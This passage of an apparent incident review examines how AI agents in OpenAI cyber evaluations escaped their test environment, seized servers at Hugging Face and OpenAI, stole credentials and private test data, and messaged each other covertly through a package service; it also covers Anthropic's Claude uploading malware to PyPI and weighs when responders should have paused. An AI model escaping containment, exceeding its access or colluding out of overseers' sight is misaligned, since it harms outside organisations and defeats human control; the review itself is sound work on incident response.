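| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

The agents' access was a better sign of the time-to-harm than the number of actions they took. On the morning of 10 July, when the activity might have seemed to be fading from these counts alone, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online. The break-in began the next day. Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level control across several groups of servers.

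The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee said the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack. This count doesn't conflict with Hugging Face's total, because most of the messages were not actions against its systems.

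### 5 July: when to restart the evaluations

By the end of 5 July, responders had found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with software that agents had added to the package service. They took the service offline at once, which was clearly right. They rebuilt it in less than six hours, so nearly all the damage they knew about was recoverable.

The harder decision was when to restart the cyber evaluations. The agents could do no new harm while the evaluations were stopped, so the time-to-harm depended on the restart date and how long the agents would then take to find another way out. Nobody could estimate that search time well, because the incident was, according to OpenAI, the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The recoverable share was also uncertain, because OpenAI could repair another internal outage, but a break-in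 elsewhere might expose private data permanently.

A longer pause would have delayed test results and perhaps a product launch, because OpenAI uses these evaluations to choose safeguards before releasing a model, but no customer would have lost a service. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of a pause, so suppose that three more days would have cost $600,000 and given engineers a 50% chance of finding the remaining way out. If a break-in at another company would have done $20 million of unrecoverable harm, the pause would have been worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 6%.

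Based on what the leaders knew, reasonable people could have put that chance above or below 6%. Agents had taken control of an internal service, but the leaders had no clear sign that the agents would attack anyone else. Two other groups had evidence that would have raised the estimate. The team in late May had seen agents reach the internet from tests that should have prevented it. On 27 June, on-call staff had found agents using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Given all this evidence, an estimate below 6% would have been hard to defend.

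OpenAI could also have restarted the evaluations with all outgoing traffic blocked by a control that didn't depend on the package service, which would have been less disruptive than a long pause. Some tests would have lacked software they needed, but the block could have worked even if the service had another flaw. Responders instead closed the weaknesses they had found and restricted requests to the service, and agents found another weakness within about a day of the restart. On 20 July, OpenAI did initially block outgoing traffic from all workloads in that research environment.

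The May and June warnings look much clearer now than they did then. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI writes that all current frontier models do so to some extent. Suppose staff see 200 worrying examples a year, and only one would lead to a $20 million break-in. Pausing for three days after each example would cost $120 million. The May observation therefore didn't necessarily justify a pause, but it did justify telling the security team and spending a few hours finding out how the agent had reached the internet.

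OpenAI's judgement of its response differs between two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says they "should have".

### 19 July: whether to wait for an explanation

The alert on 19 July came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. It flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Responders didn't yet know that ExploitGym was involved and had no evidence of a link to Hugging Face. But the company knew that agents had taken control of the same service two weeks earlier.

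If the alert was real, the next serious harm could have been minutes or hours away, because an intruder with valid credentials can use them immediately. Less than three hours later, agents had read 956 stored keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI could replace the keys, but it could not take back any data the agents had already read or copied with them.

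Pausing would again have done little more than delay research. At the invented price used above, stopping the evaluations for five and a half hours would cost about $50,000. If agents could do $2 million of unrecoverable harm in that time, the rule for acting before the cause is known favours an immediate pause if the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 2.4%. The earlier compromise of the same service made an estimate below that hard to justify.

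Responders may have been slow partly because they didn't know which runs to stop. The alert identified accounts, and staff only later connected it with ExploitGym. Even without that connection, they could have stopped every evaluation that used the package service, provided they had the authority and a working switch. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations by type across the company, which suggests it had no quick way to do this in July.

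The delay since early July had also made containment harder. On 5 July, the main job was to rebuild one service. By 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and rebuild a group of servers with its database and storage.

Stopping the agents immediately on 19 July would not have prevented further harm at Hugging Face, which had cut them off six days earlier. OpenAI learned of the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. Any account owners who hadn't noticed could still be at risk, so warning them was probably more urgent than explaining to Hugging Face what had happened.

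### What the companies could and couldn't restore

| Loss | What the companies could restore | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers and closed the flaws that let the agents in | Staff time |
| Stolen credentials | Both companies could replace them | The secrecy of anything agents had read with the old ones |
| Hugging Face's source code | The published software was intact, so it needed no repair | The secrecy of four private code repositories that agents downloaded |
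| Private test data | The originals were intact | The secrecy of any copies that strangers obtained |
| OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI rebuilt them | Research time |

How much of the copied data can be recovered depends on where the copies went. Agents downloaded one private file of 731 MB into OpenAI's own environment, where OpenAI can delete it. They also encrypted a 16 MB archive, which gives it some protection, and put it in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents put rows of private data in a public dataset, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe those rows as encrypted or say how many people downloaded them.

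Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets related to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Anyone who has the solutions can use them to inflate a model's score, so the tests may be less useful if the solutions are no longer secret. This is a much smaller harm than exposing medical records. But the agents also held credentials for databases and Hugging Face's internal messaging, so the harm could have been far worse. A team that set future priorities only by what the agents took would underestimate the danger.

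The companies' accounts of what happened to the source code differ slightly. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes in its code repositories. OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository and proposed a change, which was closed and deleted before it reached any released software. In both accounts, Hugging Face's published software was safe.

### The incidents at Anthropic

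On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan selected. This search found no other cases as serious. OpenAI also found one more version of its research model six days after reporting that it had shut the whole family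 down. A team should treat its first list of affected systems as provisional and keep searching after the urgent work is over.

Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public site for downloading Python software, and compromised a security company. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reports that someone outside Anthropic correctly identified the package.

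If a team discovers several old incidents at once, it should check such a package first, because each download can infect another computer while the package is still public. Removing the package from the site stops new downloads but doesn't remove it from computers that already have it, so the team also has to warn the people who installed it.

Disconnecting the internet would have contained these tests more simply than it would have contained OpenAI's, where agents were working around the controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Disconnecting a test like that would also end any part that needs the internet, so the testers need narrower limits or close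 monitoring from the start.

Anthropic also paused testing. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the company had resumed by 1 September under new security rules.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI is adding rules for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The rules will define which signals staff must escalate, including attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. They will also specify which teams must respond and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. With such rules, the security team might have learned of the May observation, and someone would have been clearly responsible for the restart on 7 July.

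OpenAI has also set time limits. Its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

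On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. Allowing another 30 minutes for the notification would still have left more than an hour and a half. But a different security tool raised that alert, so the new rule would help in a similar case only if OpenAI applies it to alerts from every source and responders can tell what to pause.

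OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring will probably work better on this case than on an unfamiliar one. The company already had such monitoring in July but wasn't using it on these evaluations.

The changes have disrupted OpenAI's model development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the incident may not account for all of the disruption. Still, going a few more days without one cyber evaluation in early July would probably have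 been much less disruptive.

### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment for the assessment. Their investigation focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It didn't cover OpenAI's response, the events in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigation didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't confirm its claims.

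OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report's narrow scope is therefore a bigger limitation than the redactions.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only a short period, criticised the company's monitoring as inadequate, and noted that it hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. A month earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

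CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. No independent investigator has publicly reported why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or why it took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July.
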